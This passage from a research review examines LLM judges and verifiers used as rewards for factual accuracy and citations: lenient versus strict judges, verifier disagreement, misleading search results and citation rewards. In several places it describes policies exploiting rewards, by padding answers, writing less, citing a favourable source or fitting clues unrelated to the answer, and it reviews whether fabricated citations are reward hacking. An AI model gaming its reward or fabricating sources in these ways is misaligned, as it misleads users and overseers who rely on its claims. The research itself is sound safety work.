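Legal citations can test cleanly whether models mistake a shared topic for support, because an American citation often names both a case and a page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, altered some of them, and gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited case or page. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models caught the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, the text came from the right case but usually dealt with another issue. The models caught 37% to 61% of these errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, and accepted the rest because the topic matched. The true miss rate may be a little lower, since a changed page sometimes still supports the point. In a small check, legal analysts agreed with Verma's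 labels 84% to 88% of the time.

Verifiers can miss altered numbers for a similar reason. Most of the words in "The last keeper left in 1986" match the passage, and only the date is wrong. *NumPert* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply when researchers edited the numbers in claims, even for leading models of the time. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a judge can easily fail by relying on overlapping words, especially when the claim spells out a number and the evidence uses digits. Training on altered claims helped a great deal. On the hardest alterations, models with 0.6 billion parameters that had this training beat models with 32 billion that did not.

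Reliance on memory is harder to detect, because the verdict may well be correct. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test for it by deleting evidence. The judge gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers then remove those sentences and ask again, repeating this for several rounds. A judge that relies on the evidence should soon answer that it has too little information. Models without special training often kept their verdict instead, citing an irrelevant sentence or nothing. One example claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, which a judge can easily confirm from memory after the supporting sentence is removed. The test is imperfect because another sentence sometimes also supports the claim, in which case the judge is right to keep its verdict.

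In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models labelling texts about public figures followed the text whenever it contained relevant evidence, even if that evidence conflicted with their memory. They relied on memory when the text lacked such evidence, and mostly when it gave the person's exact name. If claim verifiers behave the same way, they will rely on memory most often for well-known subjects on which the search has found little. This does not reduce accuracy when the memory is correct. But the policy and the verifier are both language models, probably trained on much of the same text, so they may have learned the same false claim, and the verifier then confirms the policy's mistake.

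### Why equal scores can hide different judges

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested judges that developers might use to reward research assistants for good citations. Their Deep-Research Citation Benchmark is one long report on about 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. The team altered about 60% of its claims with 19 kinds of edit, such as giving a wrong date, inflating a figure, swapping cause and effect, or mixing true and false statements. The report yields 624 pairs, each containing a claim and a page cited for it. For each pair, the judge decides whether the page is relevant and, separately, whether it supports the claim.

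One altered claim describes a Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, as a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook. A judge that only matched topics would accept the claim, because the cited page covers Taylor series. But the page defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim.

Six language models proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the disagreements. By these labels, the cited page supports the claim in only 18.4% of pairs. The team then scored eight judges by F1, which for this task is

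$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c},$$

where $a$ is the number of good claims accepted, $b$ the number of bad claims accepted and $c$ the number of good claims rejected. On factual support, the scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and all the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so the benchmark cannot establish which judge is best.

Because $b$ and $c$ enter the formula in the same way, a lenient judge and a strict one can have the same F1. Leung and colleagues show the two error rates in a chart and print only a few of the values, but the rest can be calculated from their published scores. The table's last column gives the pass-rate drift, which is the share of pairs the judge accepts minus the share labeled as supported.

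| Judge | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass-rate drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 14% | 18% | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 10% | 20% | +5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 10% | 19% | +4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 5% | 33% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 3% | 37% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 2% | 45% | −7 |
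| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 2% | 47% | −7 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have practically the same F1, but they would train a policy differently if used as rewards. Suppose an answer earns a reward only if the judge accepts every claim in it, and the judge's errors are independent. An answer with four supported claims then passes 45% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini ($0.82^4$) and 9% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro ($0.55^4$). Cutting the answer to one supported claim raises the chance of a reward less than twofold with GPT-5.4-mini and sixfold with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the stricter Gemini 3.1 Pro puts much more pressure on the policy to write less. The policy also learns less from the stricter judge on hard questions. If only one answer in a group of eight is fully supported, that judge will usually reject all eight, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

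The lenient judge has the opposite weakness, because it rewards padding with unsupported claims. Suppose that the reward gives credit for each accepted claim, as the detail term in the Meta project does. GPT-5.4-mini would accept an average of 1.4 of every ten unsupported claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.2, so padding would earn about seven times as much credit from GPT-5.4-mini. Leung and colleagues similarly predict that high false positive rates invite exploitation and that high false negative rates lead to hedging and too few citations, but they did not train a policy to test this.

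They also conclude that developers should worry more about strictness than about fabricated claims. On average, the judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as partial truths and wrong attributions, and nearly all outright negations. All eight judges had a higher false negative rate than false positive rate. But unsupported pairs outnumber supported ones in this benchmark, so the three most lenient judges made more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, accepted about 71 unsupported pairs and rejected about 21 supported ones. The figures for each kind of edit also leave out many of the unsupported pairs. About 82% of pairs lacked support, but the team had altered only about 60% of the claims. The other unsupported pairs presumably contain unaltered claims whose cited page covers the topic without backing them up.

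Wang's team used GPT-OSS-120B, the strictest judge on good claims, for training, with a reward that required support for every claim. Their prompts and evidence were different, so the 47% does not carry over directly, but combining a strict judge with that requirement could make full reward rare for long answers.

### When two verifiers disagree

All these error rates depend on correct labels. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, show how much the choice of verifier can matter when nobody has labelled the claims. In an audit of Reddit Answers, a search feature that summarises users' comments, they used two verifiers to check 2,000 claims from its answers against those comments. The verifiers were a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a model specialised in deciding whether a document supports a claim, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model prompted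 to act as a judge.

MiniCheck and the general-purpose judge received the same evidence in three stages: first the comments quoted in the answer, then those listed as sources but not quoted, and finally the eight most similar comments from the same discussions that the answer had not used. MiniCheck found no support at any stage for 28.8% of the claims, and the judge found none for 11.0%. Both rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%.

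For about 20% of all claims, the general-purpose judge found support and MiniCheck found none. If MiniCheck were always right, the general-purpose judge would have a false positive rate of 70%. If the general-purpose judge were always right, MiniCheck would have wrongly rejected 23% of the supported claims. The audit cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. As Goyal and colleagues note, MiniCheck's published balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) is only 77.4%. Even the 8.7% is not a guaranteed minimum, since both verifiers may make the same mistake.

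Disagreement between verifiers affects any training result that relies on their verdicts. Switching from MiniCheck to GPT-4o-mini would lower the measured share of unsupported claims by 18 percentage points on the same answers. Rates from different verifiers are therefore not comparable, and a rate from one verifier is a more reliable measure of how it behaves on those answers than of their accuracy. Comparisons made with the same verifier may be more reliable. For example, both verifiers found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance. But during training, the policy may learn to write the claims on which verifiers disagree, and then a gain measured with one verifier can disappear when measured with another.

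The two verifiers agreed moderately on the quoted comments, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the unused comments, kappa was only 0.09. Goyal and colleagues had selected those comments for their similarity to the claim, so the verifiers may have disagreed about how strongly a related comment supports the claim.

Human review helps, but some cases are still difficult to judge. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, the six models that proposed labels disagreed on factual support for 115 pairs. On those pairs, each model matched the human reviewer's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time.

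### The verdicts that judges leave unused

A judge could avoid many wrong acceptances by answering that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested how often judges give a one-sided verdict when one of those answers would be correct. The main test used AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. The judges received that evidence directly, so a poor search could not explain their errors.

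Annotators had labelled the evidence for 150 claims as conflicting or cherry-picked. Four models, tested individually, answered "supported" or "refuted" for between 21% (Mistral Small 4) and 48% (GPT-OSS-120B) of these claims. They also gave one of these two verdicts for 9% to 29% of 35 claims with insufficient evidence. One of the conflicting claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three judges ignored the qualification and called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

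These rates came from a prompt that described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts and explained each in a clause, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%. When the prompt omitted the "conflicting" option, the earlier panel gave a one-sided verdict on 89% of the conflicting claims, compared with 19% when the option was available. VeriScore also allows only "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts, so a judge cannot report a conflict.

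The judges could often identify the conflicts that their verdicts had ignored. In a separate conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence contained both support and contradiction, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims it had judged one-sidedly, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The method was not reliable enough to draw conclusions about the other two models. Better reading comprehension or better search will not necessarily fix this error, because the evidence given to the judge already contains both sides.

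Xu counts "supported" and "refuted" verdicts together, so these figures are not false positive rates. The effect on training depends on the reward. If the verifier calls a conflicting claim supported, the answer earns undeserved credit under a support-based reward, but if it calls the claim refuted, the whole answer loses its reward under a contradiction-based reward.

The labels are also uncertain. Before a planned human review, two people applied the same written rules to 20 claims. They agreed on 10, and there was no claim that both thought should keep the "conflicting" label. Xu did not complete the full review and presents all the rates as disagreement with the dataset. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same claim. When Xu ran GPT-OSS-120B through two hosting services with the same prompt, the verdicts matched on only 78% of 279 claims.

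### Tracing an error to its source

A wrong verdict may come from the search, the judge or the checks that follow, and overall accuracy does not show which. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by tracking the evidence that human annotators identified for each claim. In their system, retrieval returns candidate passages, and search control sets the queries and determines whether to search again. A selection step keeps at most eight passages for the judge, and a program then checks the judge's verdict against a set of rules. If the annotators' evidence never appears among the candidates, retrieval missed it. If the judge receives all of it and the final verdict is still wrong, more searching is unlikely to help.

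The team tested 293 claims, using a nine-billion-parameter model as the judge. About a third came from AVeriTeC and the rest from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two collections of claims checked against Wikipedia. They first searched small stores built from the annotators' evidence, which made that evidence easy to find. A single search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still gave wrong answers on 62 of those claims, and in 56 of these cases the judge had received the complete evidence. More elaborate search control used two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain.

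When they repeated the test with all of Wikipedia and large collections of archived web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the loss came from the 65 that annotators had labelled as lacking enough information. For 39 of these, the small stores had contained nothing on the subject, and the system had correctly abstained on all but one. With all of Wikipedia available, the search could find pages about the subject, and the system called 48 of the 65 claims supported or refuted. As in Verma's result, the system seems to have mistaken a familiar topic for evidence. However, the team did not check whether these verdicts had real support that the annotators had missed.

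The program's four validation rules are meant to stop verdicts that the judge cannot justify. A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". The table shows the results for the small stores.

| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts changed | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | The judge has marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict, with confidence of at least 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
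| Coverage | For "supported", the judge reports that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | The verdict is "conflicting" if, and only if, passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution review | For claims with words such as "said" or "declared", a second check confirms who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The other nine changes replaced one wrong verdict with another. Overall, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and added five. The net loss was entirely on AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. On the Wikipedia claims, correct verdicts rose by one. The attribution review caused most of the losses, partly because a simple list of words triggered it. It examined a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because the program treated the noun "states" as a verb.

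The stance rule also caught verdicts that contradicted the judge's own reasoning. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the judge found the right passage and reasoned correctly that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The same thing happened with four other false claims. A reward based only on the final verdict would have been given for all five. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence, eight produced verdicts that contradicted their own assessment of the passages.

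In these five cases, changing the verdict from "supported" to "not enough information" does not affect accuracy, because the correct verdict was "refuted". The change would improve a support-based reward, which would no longer credit the false claims. It would not help a contradiction-based reward, which accepts both verdicts. A strict rule can even make a contradiction-based reward more lenient. For example, the judge correctly refuted a claim that Milwaukee County had declared its first coronavirus case by March 11, 2020, but the word "declared" triggered the attribution review, which changed the verdict to "not enough information". A contradiction-based reward would then have accepted the false claim.

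Across the ten judges, the three rules in use removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22, but the effect varied by judge. One judge had a net gain of four correct verdicts. Another had a net loss of fifteen, mostly because it often reported too little coverage for claims it had correctly marked as supported.

### The price of strictness

Making a judge more cautious usually means rejecting more good claims. When Verma told models to check whether the cited page supported the point, they caught more of the wrong pages (10 to 28 percentage points more in court opinions) but also rejected more valid citations. The same tradeoff appeared between models without that instruction. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages and rejected 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and rejected 4%.

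Reducing one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence does not always make a judge report more conflict where there is none. Xu had judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra then gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but it wrongly described the evidence as conflicting for 11 more claims. GPT-OSS-120B gave 14 fewer one-sided verdicts without making the opposite error more often.

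Saying less may be the easiest way for a policy to raise its score under a strict judge. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which tests whether generated descriptions match structured data, gives an example. When one smaller model wrote without seeing the data, its texts were shorter and contained fewer names and numbers. A higher share of their claims passed the checks (26.1%, against 19.7% with the data), although each text contained fewer verified claims on average (1.29 against 1.60). The model was not trained on these scores, but a reward based on factual precision would favour the less informative texts.

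Strict judges also reject some kinds of good claims more often than others. In two of Pavlíček and colleagues' cases, two passages together supported a claim, but the judge marked each as only partial support, and the stance rule removed the correct verdict. In other cases, the judge did not take a simple step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. The second pattern is the team's tentative reading of a few cases, made with help from an AI model.

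If strict judges often reject correct inferences, they would reward copying over reasoning. For example, one page might give 1871 as the year the Carrow Head lighthouse opened, and another might give 1968 as the year its last keeper left. A policy might correctly conclude that keepers worked there for 97 years. A strict judge could accept both dates but reject that claim because neither page contains the number 97. A policy that learned to avoid such rejections, as the policies in Egashira and colleagues' experiments did, would give the two dates and leave the subtraction to the reader. A strict judge may still be better if a lenient one would let the policy invent the dates.

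## How can search supply support for a false claim?

A judge that reads its evidence perfectly can still reward a false claim, because the search determines what it reads. Suppose the policy writes that Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1817, when it really opened in 1871. A travel site has the same error, and its page begins "Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1817." The verifier uses the claim itself as the search query, as VeriScore does. The search engine ranks pages higher when they resemble the query, so the travel page comes first. The heritage charity's page says that keepers "first lit the lamp in the autumn of 1871", which shares fewer words with the query, so it ranks much lower. The judge reads the travel page and correctly reports that it supports the claim, so the policy receives a reward for a false date.

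### What the query finds and the passage leaves out

A neutral query, such as "When did Carrow Head lighthouse open?", contains no date, so it gives the travel page less of an advantage. Even a modest advantage can matter when the verifier retrieves several pages. Suppose that 5% of the pages returned by a neutral query repeat the error, compared with 15% for a query that repeats the claim. If the pages are independent and one supporting page is enough, the chance of finding support among ten results is

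$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40 \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80.$$

These percentages are invented, and the real effect will vary by subject. For a famous rumour, a query that repeats the claim may bring up articles debunking it. The danger is greater for small errors that nobody has corrected. Binary RAR keeps the policy's errors out of the query by searching with a reference answer, but this requires a reference answer for every prompt.

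The verifier may then show the judge only a short passage from the page. Suppose a history of Carrow Head contains the sentence "The light opened in 1817." On the full page, "the light" refers to an older beacon on the harbour wall. A judge that sees only the page's title and this sentence will reasonably conclude that it supports the claim.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of problem occurs in deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They took snippets that two open-source systems had extracted from web pages and had a language model check whether the full page supported each one. By this check, the page did not support 3.8% of snippets from one system and 6.4% from the other. If a verifier had similar rates and used one snippet per claim, it would use one or two misleading snippets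 on average to check a biography with 35 claims, though not all of these would support a false claim.

Summaries can be riskier than snippets, because a verifier that summarises its search results before judging them may give the judge false evidence even when every original page is accurate. One of the two systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, summarised all the pages returned for a query together, and 62% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. The other, MS-Agent, summarised one page at a time, and 0.9% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. The comparison is rough because the systems use different models and the mistakes include missing citations as well as invented facts.

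### One error on many pages

Suppose five other websites copy the opening date from the travel site. A search may then return six pages that give the date as 1817 and one that gives it as 1871. The six pages all depend on one misprint, even though they look like six confirmations. If the travel site later cites one of the copies as its source, the result is circular sourcing, in which pages cite one another without independent evidence.

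Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how language models respond to such repetition. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, building or other subject. The tables disagreed on one detail, and each named an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

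The team then set one government agency against social media accounts in three ways:

- Two different accounts gave the same information in separate tables. All 13 models now favoured the social media version, and the preference shifted by an average of 34 percentage points.
- A single table named both accounts, so the information appeared only once. The models kept their preference for the agency, with a shift of only 6 points.
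- The same account's table appeared twice. There was no second source, yet the preference shifted by 30 points, and all the models favoured the repeated version.

The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

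### Do judges weigh the credibility of a source?

FActScore avoided much of this problem by relying on Wikipedia alone. A verifier that searches the open web must either judge which pages to trust or treat them all alike. In VeriScore, the judge checks only whether the search results support the claim, so it can follow its instructions correctly and still accept the travel site's date.

Schuster and colleagues note that earlier research, such as *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024), examined the relevance and style of evidence rather than who published it. More recent experiments show that recognising a reliable source and relying on it are separate abilities.

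In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models conflicting reports from two observers, along with a record of how often each observer had been right. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else. A model that relied on the records should switch to the other observer. In a separate test, they varied whether the reports came from independent evidence. The table shows results for five of the 13 models.

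| Model | Identifies the more reliable observer | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All five models could nearly always say which observer had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records when choosing between the reports. GPT-6 Sol followed the records every time and hardly responded to independence, perhaps because the records had already determined its choice. As judges, these models might accept different false claims from the same search results. When a trusted record settled the question, all five chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time, so a test with clear evidence would not reveal these differences.

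Explicit instructions can change this behaviour. When two other 27-billion-parameter Qwen models were given a structured record of the evidence, adding a principle for weighing it increased the effect of an observer's history by 39 and 47 points. A nine-billion-parameter model showed no comparable change. These experiments stated each observer's history in the prompt, whereas a web page rarely comes with a count of its past errors.

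Asking a model in general terms to consider whether documents are trustworthy may achieve little. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a method for detecting conflicts between claims and retrieved documents. By default, the method treats every document equally. In a small trial, a model assessed how trustworthy the documents were before rewriting its answers. GPT-OSS-20B's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

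Pages written by language models may also support false claims. The model that wrote a page may have learned the same errors as the policy, as may a judge that relies on memory. The page may also use similar wording to the policy, which would help it rank highly in a search based on the claim. If people publish the policy's answers online, a verifier with live search could later find the policy's errors and treat them as evidence. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models tend to favour machine-written information when sources conflict, so a judge may accept these pages too readily even when better evidence is available.

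### When the supporting page is a correction

A page can repeat a false claim to correct it. Suppose a local historian writes, "Many guidebooks say that Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1817. The builders' accounts show that this is a misprint." The page closely matches a search for the false claim because it quotes the error. If the search snippet contains only the words "Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1817", the judge receives text that appears to support the claim, without the correction.

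Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, added a second check to catch such cases. Their system first labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. It also gives each piece a quality score from 0 to 1, which is the average of four ratings:

- how directly the evidence addresses the claim
- how well its names, dates, places and numbers match
- how reliable the source appears
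- how much factual content it provides

The system adds up the scores for each side and keeps the stronger side's evidence, leaving out low-quality items. It then asks a language model whether this evidence establishes the claim. If so, the second check tests whether the evidence confirms the claim directly and independently. This check rejects evidence that only quotes a claim or rumour, consists of a headline or the opening of a fact-check, concerns a different subject, time or scope, or is related but states no relevant fact.

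Removing this check reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 88.5% on FEVER's Wikipedia claims. Accuracy fell most, from 88.5% to 68.5%, on a different kind of task, in which the system decides which of several conflicting Community Notes (corrections that users write on the social network X) deserves priority. On the other five datasets, accuracy fell by 0 to 3.5 percentage points.

The check's benefit also depended on the rest of the system, so adding it to another verifier may not improve accuracy. When the team ran a version that received evidence as plain text, without structured fields such as proposed answers and page identifiers, removing the check raised accuracy on FEVER from 82.4% to 86.5% and on the notes task from 76.9% to 79.4%.

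It also would not stop the original error about Carrow Head, because the travel site states the false date directly and its page could pass the second check. Copied pages can also outweigh an original record, because CoVer adds up the quality scores without adjusting for shared origins. Three copies scoring 0.6 each would total 1.8, more than a single original record with a perfect score of 1.

CoVer's main experiments supplied the evidence in advance, and the team did not use CoVer as a training reward. CoVer has only two verdicts, and it labels a claim "refuted" whenever the supporting evidence fails the check. Under a contradiction-based reward, a whole answer could therefore lose its reward because one true claim had weak evidence.

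### When the policy chooses the source

In the cases so far, the verifier finds the evidence, and the policy influences the search only through the wording of its claims. Other systems require the policy to cite its own sources and check the claim against those pages. This removes the need for a separate search but gives the policy more control over the evidence. A policy that has found both the travel site and the heritage charity's page can cite whichever one supports its answer.

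A citation can also pass one test and fail another. The table shows four possible citations for the claim that the lighthouse opened in 1817.

| Cited page | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deleted local history page | No | Cannot check | Cannot check |
| The county's page on fishing permits | Yes | No | No |
| The heritage charity's page, which says 1871 | Yes | Yes | No |
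| The travel site, which says 1817 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last citation passes all three tests, yet the claim is false. The tests measure whether a citation is usable and accurate, not whether its source is correct.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied these three tests to reports written by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements attributed to them. A reward that checked only links and relevance would give these models high scores despite their many unsupported claims.

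The team also varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, for two models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports an average fall of about 42%, but this is the average of the two drops in percentage points. In relative terms, the share fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred as the limit rose from 2 to 10. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% at every limit.

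Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since the models had to combine facts from more sources. The researchers' method of matching citations to statements may also have contributed. When a passage ended with a citation, their program applied that citation to every earlier sentence in the passage that lacked one, so a report with long passages between citations could score badly because of its formatting.

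Hirsch and colleagues provide some evidence that poor citation support can come from citation mistakes rather than invented facts. They traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the component that assembled them. About 31% of that component's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. If a reward measures citation support, some of the improvement during training may therefore come from better citation rather than more accurate claims.

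### Rewarding citations that exist

In a Stanford course project, Rushank Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained a policy using only the first and simplest kind of test. The policy answered medical questions from memory, and a program searched scholarly databases for each reference. The reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1u,$$

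where $N$ is the number of references, $N_{\text{valid}}$ and $N_{\text{invalid}}$ are the numbers that the program did and did not find, and $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references received −1. The program did not check whether a paper was relevant or supported the answer.

Training reduced an eight-billion-parameter model's share of invalid references from 85.5% to 76.7%. But on one question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model had cited a relevant study, while the trained model shifted toward better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Famous papers are easier to remember correctly, and the reward gave them full credit even when they did not answer the question.

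The reward also had a flaw that the policy did not exploit. Goyal gave answers without references a score of −1 to discourage them, but the average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so the policy could have raised its average by citing nothing. It still gave about 7.7 references per answer, probably because it rarely tried leaving them out. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy usually exploits only the weaknesses it encounters often enough.

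### Are fake citations reward hacking?

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) investigated whether ordinary training might encourage models to invent sources. He registered his predictions and analysis plan before querying any models. The study used 900 questions on law, science and medicine, and 12 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Some questions were about well-known works, some were about obscure ones, and others had no correct citation.

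Among models that had gone through instruction or preference training, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced about 28 percentage points less fabrication than the request for citations. Among models without this training, asking for citations reduced fabrication from 9% to 1%, partly because they often cited nothing. However, another model without this training, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for sources.

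Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer that used features such as the number and format of citations but never checked whether the sources existed. It scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scorer was mostly rewarding the number of citations. A reward with this weakness would favour answers with more fake sources.

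But one of Naboulsi's main predictions failed. He expected that if the reward was causing fabrication, fabrication would increase most during training for obscure but real works, where an honest answer would be difficult. The increase was not concentrated there, even after he added three models to make the test more sensitive. His conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". The trained models may just follow instructions more closely and invent sources when they cannot remember real ones. To show that the reward causes this behaviour, researchers would need to change the reward during training and compare the results.

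The study also shows that a verifier with web search can change over time. Naboulsi used one to check citations that an earlier database search had not confirmed. Partway through the study, the share it labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had barely changed. The verifier had also started searching less, but when its search effort later recovered, the share stayed at about 50%. If this happened during reinforcement learning, the same answer could earn a different reward depending on when the verifier checked it.

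### Rewarding a complete chain of evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter reward for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. For example, an agent might have to name a memoir's author who is described only as the first keeper of a lighthouse that opened in 1871. The agent could guess the right author without checking the lighthouse, or invent a lighthouse to complete its explanation. A reward based only on the final answer would give full credit in both cases.

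The new reward first divides the question into separate factual statements with missing names. To get credit for a statement, the agent must fill in the names and cite pages that support the completed statement. The statement must also connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements. If $r$ is the share of statements that meet these conditions and $r_{\max}$ is the highest share in the group, a correct answer receives

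$$R = 0.7 + 0.3\frac{r}{r_{\max}}.$$

A wrong answer receives no reward. Suppose one correct answer satisfies eight of ten statements, the most in its group, and another satisfies only two. The first receives 1 and the second 0.775, so most of the reward still depends on finding the right answer, but taking a shortcut reduces it.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues added two rules to prevent agents from exploiting the citation check. The judge considers at most 20 cited pages, because an agent could otherwise cite large numbers of pages in the hope that some would support its statements. The second rule requires statements to connect to the answer. The team reports that without this requirement, a four-billion-parameter agent learned during training to find names that fitted individual clues but had nothing to do with the final answer. The agent did worse on all four benchmarks, and its score on GAIA,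 a test of general assistant tasks, fell from 50.2% to 44.0%.

With all the rules in place, the new reward worked better than one based only on the final answer. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained with the new reward scored 24.8% when allowed long searches, compared with 18.9% for the agent trained with the final-answer reward. On a set of questions that both agents had solved, the agent trained with the new reward also cited more pages and supported more of the required statements.

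The reward does not test whether the cited pages are credible. In a small human review, the judge was correct on 95.1% of 164 statements, but the review measured only whether the judge had read the cited pages correctly. Although the training data provides the correct final answer, the names an agent gives for the intermediate steps do not have to match those used to construct the question. An agent could therefore name the wrong lighthouse in an intermediate step, cite a page with the same error and still earn full credit for that step if its final answer was correct.

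## How should a reward treat a claim on which search finds nothing?

The claim that Thomas Ord was the first keeper at Carrow Head is true, but no search can confirm it. If the policy had instead invented a keeper called Samuel Pell, a search would have found just as little. In both cases a careful judge reports that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, and the reward function must convert that report into a number.

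Search often finds no evidence for or against a claim. Among the claims that Song and colleagues had people label, about 14 times as many were neither supported nor contradicted as were contradicted. Many evaluation tools count such claims as failures. *TriQua* (2026), a metric, gives no credit for facts that the evidence contradicts or is neutral on. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) classes claims without support from trustworthy sources as a type of hallucination. For one of its metrics, it also limits Google searches to pages from the past year, which avoids outdated evidence but may leave some older facts without support.

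### Pass, fail or partial credit

Suppose that search finds the relevant page for an obscure claim 20% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and that the judge is then always right. The other 80% of the time, search finds nothing. A contradiction-based reward lets silence pass, so a false claim passes 80% of the time and a true one 100%. A support-based reward fails silence, so a false claim never passes and a true one passes 20% of the time. A compromise is to give silence a partial credit $c$ between 0 and 1. The expected scores are then

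$$\text{false claim: } 0.8c, \qquad \text{true claim: } 0.2 + 0.8c.$$

The gap between them is 0.2 for any value of $c$, because searches that find nothing add the same amount to both. More generally, the gap equals $r$, the probability that search finds the page, so raising $r$ from 20% to 40% would double the gap.

The next table compares this obscure claim with a well-documented one, for which search finds the page 90% of the time.

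| Claim | Silence fails ($c=0$) | Half credit ($c=0.5$) | Silence passes ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
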